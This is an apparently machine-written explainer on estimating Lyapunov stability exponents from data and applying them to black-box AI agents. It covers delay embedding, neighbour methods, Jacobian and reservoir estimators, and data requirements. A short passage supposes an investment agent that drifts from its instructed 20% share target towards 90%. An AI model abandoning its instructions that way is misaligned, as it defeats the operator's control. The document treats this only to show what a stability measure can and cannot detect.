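# Can stability exponents of black-box AI agents be estimated from their behaviour?

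## What is a stability exponent, and what would it say about an AI agent?

A Lyapunov exponent, sometimes loosely called a stability exponent, measures how quickly two nearly identical states of a system move apart or come together. It is the standard measure of chaos, and physicists have computed it for convection models, chemical reactions and fluid flows. More recently, researchers have begun to compute it, or quantities modelled on it, for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model takes a series of actions towards a goal. Some of these researchers can observe only the agent's outputs.

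### States, trajectories and the exponent

The state of a system is everything that, together with the rule the system follows and any random draws, determines what it does next. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed. The angle alone isn't enough, because a pendulum pointing straight down may be at rest or halfway through a swing.

The rule of evolution turns the current state into the next one. For a system that moves in steps, *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) writes the rule as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). The sequence of states the rule produces is a trajectory. If the current state allows only one future, the system is deterministic.

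Now start two trajectories a tiny distance δ₀ apart. If the distance after t steps behaves on average like

δₜ ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt)

then λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive λ means that small differences grow exponentially, and a negative λ means that they die out. Wolf, Swift and colleagues (1985), in *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series*, published the first algorithms for estimating non-negative exponents from experimental records, and they define a system with at least one positive exponent as chaotic. "At least one" because a system has as many exponents as its state has dimensions: a small difference can grow in one direction while it shrinks in another. The largest exponent is the one that usually matters, since almost any small difference has some part that points in the fastest-growing direction, and that part soon swamps the rest. "The exponent", without further qualification,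 means the largest.

Strictly, the definition takes two limits, with the starting distance going to zero and the averaging time going to infinity. The starting distance has to be infinitesimal because chaotic systems typically stay within a bounded region, so two runs can't keep separating forever. Once they are as far apart as the region allows, their distance levels off, which is called saturation, and no longer carries any information about λ.

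For a system with a single variable, the exponent has an explicit formula. The derivative f′(x) is the factor by which one step stretches a tiny gap at x, so the exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of that factor:

λ = limit, as n → ∞, of (1/n) · [ ln|f′(x₀)| + ln|f′(x₁)| + … + ln|f′(xₙ₋₁)| ]

With more variables, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian takes the place of f′.

The logistic map at parameter 4 is the usual classroom example. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1, and its rule is x → 4x(1 − x). Its exponent is ln 2, about 0.69. *Statistics of finite-time Lyapunov exponents in the Ulam map* (Anteneodo, 2018) relabels each x as z = (2/π) · arcsin √x, which turns the rule into z → 1 − 2|z − ½|. The graph of this rule is a tent with slope 2 on one side and −2 on the other, so every step doubles a small gap between two states. The relabelling does not affect the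 long-run rate, so the original map has the same exponent.

An error of one part in a million thus becomes two parts, then four, then eight. After 20 steps it has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and is as large as the whole range of x. A forecast made at the start is then no better than a guess. In general, an error of size δ reaches size one after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. Because this time grows only with the logarithm of the precision, better measurements help little. For the logistic map, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps. Wolf and colleagues make the same calculation for the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz derived from atmospheric convection. At the parameter values they use, a starting point accurate to one part in a million gives no useful forecast after about nine seconds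 of the model's time.

### What a finite record gives

Real trajectories are finite, so we can compute only the finite-time exponent, which is the same average cut off after n steps. Its value depends on where the run starts.

When the logistic map starts at 0.3, its first four steps multiply a tiny gap between trajectories by 1.6, 2.72, 0.30 and 3.95. The finite-time exponent is therefore 0.47 after one step, 0.74 after two, 0.09 after three and 0.41 after four. When the same map starts at 0.49, the two-step exponent is −0.57, which taken at face value indicates a stable system, even though the map is chaotic.

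Anteneodo derives exactly how fast this scatter shrinks for the logistic map. Across starting points, the variance of the n-step exponent is (π²/6n²) · (1 − 2⁻ⁿ). At ten steps the standard deviation is 0.13, around a true value of 0.69. This is a favourable case, because strong and weak stretches in this map tend to offset each other, which makes the scatter fall off as 1/n. If successive stretches were independent, the scatter would fall off only as 1/√n and would still be 0.29 at ten steps. All of this assumes that one knows the rule and can differentiate it.

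When some of their contemporaries questioned whether the infinite-time limit exists at all, Wolf and colleagues replied that an estimate could still usefully characterize a given data set, even one too short and noisy to approach the limit. That is a reasonable defence, but an estimate that characterizes one data set may not hold for the next one from the same system. It would have to hold there to support a forecast or a safety claim.

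### An agent as a feedback loop

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. Its context is all the text it currently has as input, including instructions, earlier messages and the results of earlier actions. From the context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token. The scores are divided by a number called the temperature before the conversion, so lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 0, also known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token. The new token is added to the context, and the model runs again.

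With an agent, this loop includes the outside world. The model writes a command, another program runs it, and the result is added to the context as well.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes text generation as a dynamical system whose state is the whole context and whose rule appends one token at each step. The fit is a little awkward. The state gets longer at each step, so the system never returns to an earlier state. At any temperature above zero, the rule also includes a random draw, so two runs from the same context can diverge without any small error having grown. An exponent for such a system therefore has to compare runs that share their random draws. If the agent uses tools, the state also includes things outside the context, such as files on a disk or the current contents of a website.

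An outside observer sees only the trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's outputs, such as messages, tool calls or stated preferences. The trace reflects only part of the agent's state, roughly as a pendulum's angle gives only part of the pendulum's state.

Estimating an exponent also requires a number for how far apart two runs are, and text has no built-in measure of distance. The common remedy is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) uses embeddings to study loops in which each output becomes the next input, and follows the path that the embeddings trace. The framework covers only finite runs, and Tacheny doesn't claim that the space of embeddings is the true state space.

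An exponent is a rate per step, so its value also depends on what counts as a step. If an agent's messages average 200 tokens, an exponent of 0.01 per token is the same as an exponent of 2 per message, even though the second figure looks more alarming.

### Why anyone would want the number

Suppose an agent had a reliable exponent of 0.05 per message. A small difference between two runs would double every 14 messages, and a difference of one thousandth of the full range would grow to fill that range in about 140 messages. This 140-message span is the prediction horizon, the most concrete thing an exponent offers. The operator would then know how long a test run is a guide to the real one, and how often someone ought to check on the agent.

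The exponent would also bear on whether an agent's decisions are reproducible. Commercial language models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from an AI company, traces this mainly to the way servers process requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the result because of rounding. These discrepancies are usually minute, and the exponent would indicate whether they stay that way over a long run.

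*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studies committees of language models that deliberate on a policy question and then recommend an option. Even in a setup where exact reruns gave identical results, rewording the case without changing its facts often changed the recommendation. An auditor who reads one transcript from such a committee, however well argued, therefore learns little about what the committee would have recommended if the case had been worded differently. The paper presents its exponent-like index as an operational measure of instability, not as proof of chaos.

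Farid notes that if the exponent of text generation is positive, an early error grows roughly exponentially over the tokens that follow. A monitor that detected this growth might intervene before the agent did any damage. Farid lists measuring the exponent as an open problem.

A positive exponent can be harmless, however. Two runs of a coding agent may differ first in variable names, then in functions, then in file layouts, and both may still end with a working program. The exponent measures sensitivity to small differences, but whether that sensitivity does any harm depends on what differs between the runs.

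*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access to AI systems by degree. Someone with black-box access can choose inputs, run the system and look at the outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers that training sets), the activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) and the gradients (derivatives of the network's computations). Grey-box access lies in between and may include, for instance, token probabilities.

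Without white-box access, the exponent can't be calculated from its formula, which averages the logarithms of derivatives, because those derivatives are unavailable. The measurer also can't make a tiny change to the internal state. The smallest possible change to a prompt is a single character, which may be a large change for the model. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), a paper on diagnosing unstable reasoning while a model is still running, defines a local expansion rate through the Jacobian, as the theory does, but states that such quantities are "not directly observable in our black-box setting". The exponent therefore has to be estimated from records, either by following paired runs or by searching one long record for moments when the system came close to an earlier state.

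### Drift is a different problem

People who deploy agents also worry about drift, a change over time in the distribution of an agent's behaviour. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies one form of it, goal drift, defined as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. An agent can have either drift or a positive exponent without the other.

Suppose an investment agent is told to keep 20% of a portfolio in shares, but each day it moves the proportion halfway from its current value towards 90%. If one run starts at 20% and another at 21%, the gap between them halves every day, so the exponent is ln ½, or about −0.69. After ten days both runs hold about 89.9% in shares, and they differ by about a thousandth of a percentage point. The agent is stable by this measure, even though it abandons its instructions in every run.

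Something similar can happen in real systems. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measures the distance between an agent's consecutive outputs and treats a small distance as a sign of stable dynamics, but it adds that repeatedly interacting agents may still be converging on incorrect shared beliefs.

In the opposite case, the proportion in shares follows the logistic map from day to day. If many copies start with proportions spread according to the map's long-run distribution, whose density is 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), that distribution stays the same at every step. About a fifth of the copies hold less than 10% in shares on day 1, about a fifth do on day 1,000, and the average is 50% throughout. There is no drift, yet two copies that start a millionth apart hold unrelated proportions after three weeks.

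The two agents need different checks. Comparing early behaviour with late behaviour immediately reveals the first agent's problem but not the second's, while paired runs reveal only the second's.

The literature on agents does not distinguish these carefully enough. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "drift" for the variety of answers across repeated runs of a single-turn prompt. The share of distinct answers was as low as 0.09 at temperature 0 and as high as 1.0 at temperature 0.7. A single turn leaves no time for behaviour to change or for runs to separate gradually, so this variety is neither drift in the sense above nor anything like an exponent.

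*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measures into one weighted score. Some measures track change over time, such as shifts in how often an agent uses each tool, while others measure inconsistency, such as variation in the length of its responses. The results come from 847 simulated workflows, so they show how the index responds to the drift assumed in the simulation, not how much real agents drift. The single score is a larger problem, because either of the two investment agents could get a low one and the operator could not tell from it which agent was managing the money.

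## How is an exponent computed from recorded data?

A record usually covers a single run, so analysts search it for moments when the system came back close to an earlier state. They treat the data following each of the two moments as separate runs with nearly the same start, and compute the exponent from how fast these runs separate. Analysts who can restart the system can launch two such runs directly.

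### Rebuilding the state from one measured quantity

A return has to be a return of the whole state, and a pendulum's angle alone doesn't show that. Two successive angles are better, because the difference between them gives the speed. Delay embedding generalizes this trick. It replaces each measurement s(t) with a list of m measurements spaced τ apart,

(s(t − (m − 1)τ), …, s(t − τ), s(t))

and treats the list, known as a delay vector, as the state. The number m is the embedding dimension and τ is the delay.

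The Hénon map, a standard test system, shows why recording one variable can be enough to recover a system's whole state. Its state is a pair of numbers, X and Y, and its rule is X → 1 − 1.4X² + Y and Y → 0.3X. Y is always 0.3 times the previous X, so two successive values of X determine the whole state.

In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that something similar holds very generally. His theorem concerns the attractor, the set of states that a system keeps visiting once it has settled down. If the delay vectors of almost any single measured quantity are long enough, they form a smoothly distorted copy of the attractor (Williams, Kutz and Manohar, 2026, *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states*). Each state then corresponds to exactly one delay vector, and the conversion is smooth in both directions. The vectors are long enough when m exceeds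 twice the dimension of the attractor, though a smaller m is often sufficient. For the Lorenz system, the original theorem requires m = 7, but Wolf and colleagues got accurate exponents with m = 3.

A distorted copy is good enough because the distortion doesn't affect the long-run growth rate. If the copy multiplies small distances by a factor between c and C, the rate measured over t steps differs from the true one by at most ln(C/c)/t, which goes to zero as t grows. But if the factors vary tenfold across the attractor, a rate measured over only ten steps can be off by as much as 0.23 per step.

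The theorem requires a deterministic system, because with random draws the same list of past values can lead to different futures. The system's attractor must have a finite dimension, and the system must be stationary, meaning that its rule stays the same for the whole record. The measured quantity must vary smoothly with the state, so a log that notes only whether x was above or below ½ doesn't qualify. The measurements must also be free of noise.

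The measured quantity also has to be generic, which rules out some choices, such as Z in the Lorenz equations. These equations, in the variables X, Y and Z, stay the same if X and Y both change sign. Two states that differ only in those signs therefore produce identical values of Z forever, and no number of delays can distinguish them.

Delay vectors don't show whether any of this is true of the system that produced the data. Random numbers can also be grouped into lists of m, and the methods below will run on those lists too.

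### Following one neighbour

Wolf and colleagues estimate the largest exponent as follows:

1. Take the first delay vector and find its nearest neighbour, ignoring vectors less than about one orbit away in time. Note the distance L.
2. Follow both vectors forward for a fixed time and note the new distance L′.
3. Keep the original trajectory but drop the neighbour. Pick a new neighbour that is close to the trajectory and lies in nearly the same direction from it as the old one now does.
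4. Repeat to the end of the record.

The estimate is the average logarithmic growth,

λ ≈ (1/total time) · [ ln(L′₁/L₀) + ln(L′₂/L₁) + … ]

Wolf and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so their exponents are in bits. Multiplying them by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts them to the convention used here.

The replacement step needs to keep the distances small because trajectories that are far apart soon reach the fold that keeps the system bounded, and may then approach each other again. Direction matters because the separation gradually turns towards the fastest-growing direction, and a badly aligned replacement undoes this. For the Lorenz system with one orbit between replacements, Wolf and colleagues calculate that an error of about 19 degrees at each replacement puts the exponent off by about 10%. The error doesn't build up, because each new stretch of growth largely corrects the previous misalignment.

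The algorithm did well on test systems without noise. For three attractors whose chaos comes from one stretch and fold per orbit, the estimate was almost always stable when the time between replacements was between half an orbit and one and a half orbits. The paper recommends checking a much wider range when the mechanism is unknown. The formula uses only the distances at the start and end of each interval between replacements, so it returns a number even if the distance did not grow exponentially in between.

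### Averaging over many neighbours

Michael Rosenstein and colleagues in 1993, and Holger Kantz in 1994, published methods that drop the replacements. These methods start from many points in the record, find neighbours for each, and average the logarithm of the distance at every later step. If nearby states separate exponentially, a plot of this average against time has a straight stretch, and the slope of that stretch is the exponent.

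Hegger, Kantz and Schreiber, in *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, a guide to their free software package TISEAN, give Kantz's version:

S(t) = average over n of ln[ average over n′ of |s(n + t) − s(n′ + t)| ]

Here n runs over the reference points, and n′ runs over all neighbours of n within a distance ε in the rebuilt space. The method tracks the distance between single measurements, not between whole delay vectors. Rosenstein's version follows only the closest neighbour of each reference point. It is still in regular use. For example, *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing* (2026) applies it to check whether a trained network's output is as chaotic as the system the network imitates.

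With a curve, unlike a single averaged number, a reader can see when the method has failed. In data from a carbon dioxide laser, Hegger and colleagues find a clear straight stretch with a slope of 0.38 per pulse maximum. The maxima are 52.2 samples apart on average, so this agrees with the slope of about 0.007 per sample from the full recording. In a recording of human breathing, the same procedure gives a curve with no straight part. They rightly conclude that no exponent can be read from it, which they could have missed with the formula of Wolf and colleagues.

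### A short fit by hand

The logistic map at parameter 4 is a convenient example because x is the whole state, so no embedding is needed. This example starts at x₀ = 0.3 and records 35 values, up to x₃₄. Every fifth value from x₀ to x₂₅ serves as a reference point. Each reference point is paired with the value closest to it among those that are at least three steps away in time and have four successors in the record. Both are then followed for four steps.

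| Pair | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ and x₆ | 0.0208 | 0.0316 | 0.0900 | 0.0053 | 0.0209 |
| x₅ and x₁₈ | 0.0182 | 0.0585 | 0.0702 | 0.2283 | 0.3042 |
| x₁₀ and x₁₄ | 0.0030 | 0.0108 | 0.0284 | 0.0155 | 0.0597 |
| x₁₅ and x₁₁ | 0.0108 | 0.0284 | 0.0155 | 0.0597 | 0.2024 |
| x₂₀ and x₃₀ | 0.0084 | 0.0301 | 0.0713 | 0.0851 | 0.2763 |
| x₂₅ and x₃ | 0.0025 | 0.0099 | 0.0384 | 0.1325 | 0.2601 |
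| Average of ln(distance) | −4.83 | −3.75 | −3.12 | −3.03 | −2.02 |

The distances don't grow steadily. After two steps, the top pair is at 0.538 and 0.448, on either side of ½. The map sends x and 1 − x to the same value, so the next step shrinks the gap from 0.0900 to 0.0053. Averaging over pairs is supposed to smooth out such irregularities.

For five equally spaced points, the least-squares slope is

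[ −2(−4.83) − 1(−3.75) + 0(−3.12) + 1(−3.03) + 2(−2.02) ] / 10 ≈ 0.63

The true exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the estimate from six pairs is within a tenth of the right answer. But the slope is 0.86 if the line covers only the first three points, and 0.53 if it leaves out the starting point. An analyst who didn't know the true exponent could not tell from the table which of the three slopes to report, and could defend any of them.

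### The analyst's choices

The fitting window is one of five things that the analyst has to choose, and all five can change the result.

The first step is to choose the delay τ. If it is too short, the entries of a delay vector are nearly equal and the vectors cluster along a diagonal line. If it is too long, the entries are almost unrelated and the vectors look random. Analysts often choose the delay at which mutual information, which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about the value τ later, first reaches a minimum. Hegger and colleagues doubt that an optimal delay exists except for a specific purpose.

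If the embedding dimension m is too small, states that are far apart in the system can coincide in the reconstruction. For example, points from the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor can coincide in two dimensions, and when they separate a moment later, they add a very large false contribution to the exponent. The false nearest neighbours test detects this by finding each vector's nearest neighbour, moving both one step ahead, and counting the pairs whose distance grows by more than a set factor. The analyst raises m until such pairs nearly vanish, which happens at m = 2 for the Hénon map and m = 3 for the Lorenz system. Raising m much further makes the estimate worse, because noise fills every added dimension and good neighbours become scarce. Methods that estimate several exponents also produce extra ones that come from the embedding rather than the system.

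The neighbourhood size ε sets how close two vectors must be to count as neighbours. A small ε leaves more room for growth before saturation, but it yields fewer pairs, and distances below the noise level are meaningless. To limit the effect of noise, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, train models of chaotic systems only on neighbours that are more than eight times the estimated noise away. They set the outer limit so that neighbourhoods hold 5% of the data on average.

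The minimum time separation keeps the analyst from comparing a trajectory with itself. In a finely sampled record, the closest vector to another is usually the next sample. The two follow the same path at a roughly constant distance, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Hegger and colleagues advise choosing a long separation. If it would have to be about as long as the whole record, they say, the system hasn't revisited its states often enough and the analyst should give up on estimating the exponent.

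The analyst also has to choose the fitting window, the stretch of the curve to which the line is fitted. The beginning of the curve is often too steep or too uneven, because the separations haven't yet turned towards the fastest-growing direction, and the end is flat because of saturation. Users of the R package that Di Narzo documents in *Lyapunov exponent* still have to choose the window themselves. One function computes the curve, and another fits a line between the start and end they enter.

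A decent safeguard, used by Hegger and colleagues, is to accept a slope only if it is the same for every m above some value and over a reasonable range of ε. A paper that reports one exponent at one setting hasn't shown this, however small its error bar. Hegger and colleagues point out that error bars don't reveal systematic errors or whether the assumptions hold.

### Fitting the map and multiplying its derivatives

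Unlike the methods described so far, Jacobian methods estimate the rule of evolution from the data. They then differentiate it and apply the exponent's formula. Jean-Pierre Eckmann and colleagues published an influential version in 1986.

For the Hénon map, the rule in delay coordinates is s(n + 1) = 1 − 1.4 s(n)² + 0.3 s(n − 1), so a small error in the pair (s(n), s(n − 1)) gets multiplied at each step by the matrix

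[ −2.8 s(n)  0.3 ]
[ 1  0 ]

The bottom row only moves the current value into the place of the previous one, so an analyst who doesn't know the rule only has to estimate the top row. They collect the neighbours of the current delay vector, look up the value that followed each one, and fit a linear formula to those values by least squares. The coefficients are the estimates of the top row's entries.

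The analyst then applies the matrices, in order along the trajectory, to a set of perpendicular unit vectors. Without correction, these vectors would soon all line up with the fastest-growing direction. So every few steps the analyst makes them perpendicular again, scales them back to length one, and records the scaling factors. The averages of the logarithms of those factors are the exponents, in order from largest to smallest.

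This gives all the exponents, including negative ones, whereas the direct methods give only the largest. It also demands more of the data, because every local fit has to be good. Hegger and colleagues show how much the estimates vary for a fairly clean laser recording, embedded in three dimensions. Local fits with 20, 40 and 160 neighbours gave 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28 for the largest exponent, and two models fitted to all the data at once gave 0.27. The direct methods gave 0.30 ± 0.02. Estimates of the second exponent varied far more, from −0.40 to −0.68. On data from a random process, the same program still returns a full set of exponents, all of them meaningless.

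Ellner, Gallant and colleagues (1991), in *Convergence Rates and Data Requirements for Jacobian-Based Estimates of Lyapunov Exponents*, estimate the rule by nonparametric regression, which fits a flexible curve without assuming its form in advance. They prove that the estimate of the largest exponent converges to the true value as the amount of data grows, even if small random shocks (dynamical noise) enter the system at every step. Later versions use a neural network as the curve. These methods tolerate dynamical noise but generally assume nearly exact measurements.

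### Machine-learning estimators

Recent estimators mostly follow this plan but use a better model of the rule. A popular choice is reservoir computing, in which a large network with fixed random connections receives the data and only a final linear layer is trained to predict the next value. When its predictions are fed back in as input, the network runs on its own and imitates the system. Because the network's equations are known, its derivatives can be calculated and the exponents computed with the matrix method above.

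*Optimizing Reservoir Computing for Reconstructing Ergodic Properties* (Kawano, Soroka and Stephens, 2026) tests this on systems with known exponents. For the logistic map, a network trained on 40,000 values had a single positive exponent, which matched ln 2. For the standard map, which has two variables, a network given only one of them still got both exponents right. For a double pendulum, a network given the two angles but not the two speeds got only three of the four exponents right. The paper also estimates the largest exponent for the changing posture of a crawling worm, where the true value is unknown, at 0.79 per second, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.96. An earlier study using another method found 0.66.

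They found that good short-term forecasts don't guarantee an accurate exponent. One network predicted the logistic map well for about three Lyapunov times (a Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time in which errors grow by a factor of e), yet its exponent had a large error. Kawano and colleagues get better results by choosing the network whose long-run distribution of values best matches the data.

One reason for such failures is that a learned model can drift into states that the real system seldom visits. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) measures how this affects an estimate of 20 exponents for Lorenz 96, a strongly chaotic test system. Evaluating the learned derivatives along the true trajectory rather than the model's own cut the squared error by 88.6% to 99.7% for all five training methods. Much of the error therefore came from the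 states the model visited, even when its derivatives were fairly accurate.

Researchers are beginning to estimate the exponents of larger systems too. Williams and colleagues reproduced the leading exponents of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaos spread out in space, from sensors on 25 of its 128 components. But they needed recordings of all 128 to train the part of their model that reads the sensors, so someone who can never see the full state can't train it that way.

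Velichko, Belyaev and Boriskov (2025), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, estimate the exponent from forecast errors, without using derivatives. They train a model to forecast one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and plot the logarithm of the typical error against the number of steps. The initial error acts as the small starting separation, so the slope estimates the exponent. On four one-variable maps, each at 500 parameter settings, the estimates explained more than 99% of the variation in the true exponents where those were positive. Negative exponents come out as roughly zero, so the method can't measure how stable a stable system is. The reported accuracy also somewhat overstates how well the method would work on an unknown system, because they tuned its settings to maximize agreement with the known exponents, which an analyst couldn't do there.

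### Restarting the system

If the analyst can set the system's state, the search for neighbours becomes unnecessary. Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published the standard procedure in 1980, for systems with known equations. Let the system settle, copy its state, and shift the copy by a tiny distance δ₀. Run both for T steps and measure the new distance d₁. Then move the copy back to distance δ₀ from the original, in the direction in which it now lies, and run both again. After K rounds,

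λ ≈ (1/(K·T)) · [ ln(d₁/δ₀) + ln(d₂/δ₀) + … + ln(d_K/δ₀) ]

Repeated rescaling keeps the distance from saturating, so the analyst can average for as long as they like. The copy also keeps its direction, which avoids the orientation errors that occur in the algorithm of Wolf and colleagues.

This procedure can give very precise estimates. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) applies it to the Lorenz system at its usual parameter values, with runs held 10⁻⁸ apart, 100,000 steps per estimate and 100,000 repetitions. The average estimate is 0.90642, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.90628 to 0.90655. A published value, 0.90563, differs from the average by less than a tenth of a percent but lies outside the interval. The interval accounts only for the scatter between repetitions, not for any systematic error.

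The logistic map shows that restarts help when data are limited. Over the same 34 steps from x₀ = 0.3 used for the table above, a paired run with a separation of one millionth, rescaled after every step, gives an exponent of 0.69. The neighbour search gave values from 0.53 to 0.86, depending on the window.

An operator can often save an AI agent's context, make a small change to it, and run both versions. The analyst then doesn't need delay vectors, close returns or a minimum time separation. This also relaxes the stationarity assumption. Both runs start at the same point in the task, so the analyst can measure their separation there without assuming that the agent behaves the same way an hour later.

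The rescaling step is harder to carry over because it requires placing the second run at an exact, tiny distance from the first in a chosen direction, and no prompt edit does that. Instead, the analyst can start many fresh pairs of runs, follow each pair until the distance between its runs saturates, average the logarithms of the distances, and fit a slope, as in the table. The starting points have to cover the situations the agent actually meets, or the result describes only a few of them. The analyst still has to choose a fitting window and measure distances between outputs, which may be identical for a while even though the underlying states already differ.

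Wolf and colleagues note that a disturbance used to probe a system must change only its current state, not the system itself. The stable investment agent, for example, moves its share of stocks halfway towards 90% each day. Suppose that two runs start at the same share, but the analyst rewords the instructions for the second run so that it aims for 91%. The gap between them grows from zero to 0.5 points, then 0.75, then 0.875, and this early growth looks like instability even though the agent is stable. A reworded instruction in a language model's context is formally part of the state, but it stays there and affects every later step, so it can have much the same effect as the changed target.

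## How many observations does an estimate need?

A single recorded run has to be long enough to return close to its earlier states often, which supplies neighbours, and for the average growth rate to settle. An analyst who can restart the system can produce neighbours whenever needed, but still has to average over enough steps.

### Filling the attractor

Suppose N recorded points cover an attractor of dimension D. Pick one point and draw a ball around it whose radius is a fraction r of the attractor's size. If the attractor is a curve, the ball holds roughly a fraction r of all the points. If it is a surface, the fraction is roughly r². In general,

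number of neighbours ≈ N · r^D

Chaotic attractors usually have a fractional D, such as 1.26 for the Hénon map. The formula also applies to them, because mathematicians define D by this scaling.

Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, turned this count into a limit on what a record can reveal. Nobody can measure local stretching around a point that has no neighbours, so N · r^D must be well above 1, which means

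N ≫ (1/r)^D

A large r would make this requirement easy to satisfy, but a distance that starts at a fraction r of the attractor's size can grow only by a factor of 1/r before it saturates. The usual choice, r = 0.1, allows a little over three doublings. N must then be well above 100 for D = 2, 100,000 for D = 5, and ten billion for D = 10. These thresholds give each point one neighbour on average. A Jacobian method that fits each local map to 20 neighbours needs 20 times as many points.

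The same formula gives the typical distance to the nearest neighbour as N^(−1/D) times the attractor's size. With 10,000 points, that distance is 1% of the attractor's size for D = 2, 16% for D = 5 and 40% for D = 10. At 40%, the gap between neighbours can grow only two and a half times before it saturates, which leaves almost no range over which to fit a line. For an agent's log of 200 messages, the distance would be 35% even if the attractor had only five dimensions.

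Sampling the same run more finely doesn't help much. Wolf and colleagues see no benefit in taking more points per orbit than the reconstruction requires. The extra points lie between existing ones on the same path, so they don't increase the number of times the system returns close to an earlier state. Logging every token instead of every message would make an agent's record hundreds of times longer without adding any such returns.

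Estimating the dimension itself takes less data. The standard method counts all pairs of points closer than r, and N points form about N²/2 pairs, so the condition becomes N² · r^D ≫ 1. Eckmann and Ruelle conclude that an estimated dimension can't exceed

2 · log N / log(1/r)

which is 2 · log₁₀ N for r = 0.1. A record of 1,000 points can therefore never yield a dimension above about 6, whatever the true value. The same record supports an exponent only if D is below 3. Put differently, an exponent needs about the square of the number of points that a dimension needs.

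The ceiling matters because a short record can make a complicated system look simple. *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) tests this on an eight-variable version of Lorenz 96 with a known dimension of 6.91. With 500 points, the estimate was between 5.57 and 5.94, close to the ceiling of 5.4. With 10,000 points, the interval widened to 5.51–7.46 and included the true value. A 32-variable version, with a dimension of about 28, still produced a rather clear straight line from 100,000 points, but its slope was too low. Using that slope as the dimension to calculate how much data is needed would give far too low a number.

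Some published estimates exceed the ceiling. Kugiumtzis, Lillekjendlie and Christophersen (1994), in *Chaotic time series Part I*, list dimensions of 4.8 and 5.8 that researchers had obtained from ancient climate records of 230 points, for which the ceiling is 4.7. Kugiumtzis and colleagues single out the climate results as possibly unreliable.

### Competing rules

Wolf and colleagues had already derived a rule from the geometry of their algorithm, which requires each replacement neighbour to fall inside a narrow cone around the old direction. The distances and angles they accepted in practice imply that an estimate needs between 10^D and 30^D points. They also count how many orbits a run must complete to sample the stretching properly. They expect 10 to 100 orbits to be enough for the Lorenz and Rössler systems (the latter is another three-variable test case), and roughly the square of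 that for a system with two positive exponents.

Smith (1988), in *Intrinsic limits on dimension calculations*, derived a much stricter bound for dimension estimates, which other authors usually quote as 42^D. If points fill a D-dimensional cube evenly, neighbourhoods of size r near the edge extend outside the cube and contain too few points, which multiplies the estimated dimension by (1 − r)/(1 − r/2). To keep the error below 5%, r must be less than about 1/10.5. The smallest neighbourhoods must also be at least as large as the typical spacing between the N points, N^(−1/D). Fitting the slope over a fourfold range of r therefore requires a spacing of at most 1/42, so N must be at least 42^D.

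This is stricter than necessary, because a dimension estimate averages over all pairs and doesn't require every point to have a neighbour at the smallest scale. Nerenberg and Essex replied to Smith in 1990, and their results led to a milder rule of 10^(2 + 0.4D) points. *Estimating fractal dimensions* describes even this as too strict. For a dimension of about 7, the rule requires 63,000 points, several times more than the Lorenz 96 test needed. The review also criticises the rule for not making clear whether D is the dimension of the attractor or of the embedding.

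| Rule | Quantity | D = 2 | D = 5 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckmann and Ruelle, r = 0.1 | exponent | 100 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Wolf and colleagues | exponent | 100–900 | 100,000–24 million | 10¹⁰–6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Eckmann and Ruelle, r = 0.1 | dimension | 10 | 320 | 100,000 |
| Nerenberg and Essex | dimension | 630 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Smith | dimension | 1,800 | 130 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

None of these rules is precise. With r = 1/e, Eckmann and Ruelle's requirement for an exponent at D = 10 drops from ten billion points to 22,000, but the analyst would then be fitting a slope to growth by a factor of only 2.7, which is a poor basis for an estimate. Under all of the rules, the requirement grows exponentially with D. An analyst who doesn't know whether D is 3 or 10 is therefore uncertain about the requirement by a factor of at least ten million, which matters much more than the choice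 between the two rules for exponents.

### Why small records sometimes work

Some published methods need little data. Rosenstein and colleagues designed their 1993 method for small data sets and tested it on records of 100 to 5,000 points. Kugiumtzis and colleagues note that about 1,000 points of simulated data have been enough to give reliable exponents. Other methods for short records have recovered reasonable sets of exponents from 5,000 points in three- or four-dimensional spaces and from 10,000 points in five-dimensional spaces.

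These results don't contradict the bound. Rosenstein and colleagues used the logistic map, the Hénon map, the Lorenz system and the Rössler system, whose attractors have dimensions of at most about 2.1, so 10^D is at most about 120. An attractor also has a lower dimension than the space that contains it, so 10,000 points may be plenty for an attractor in a five-dimensional space.

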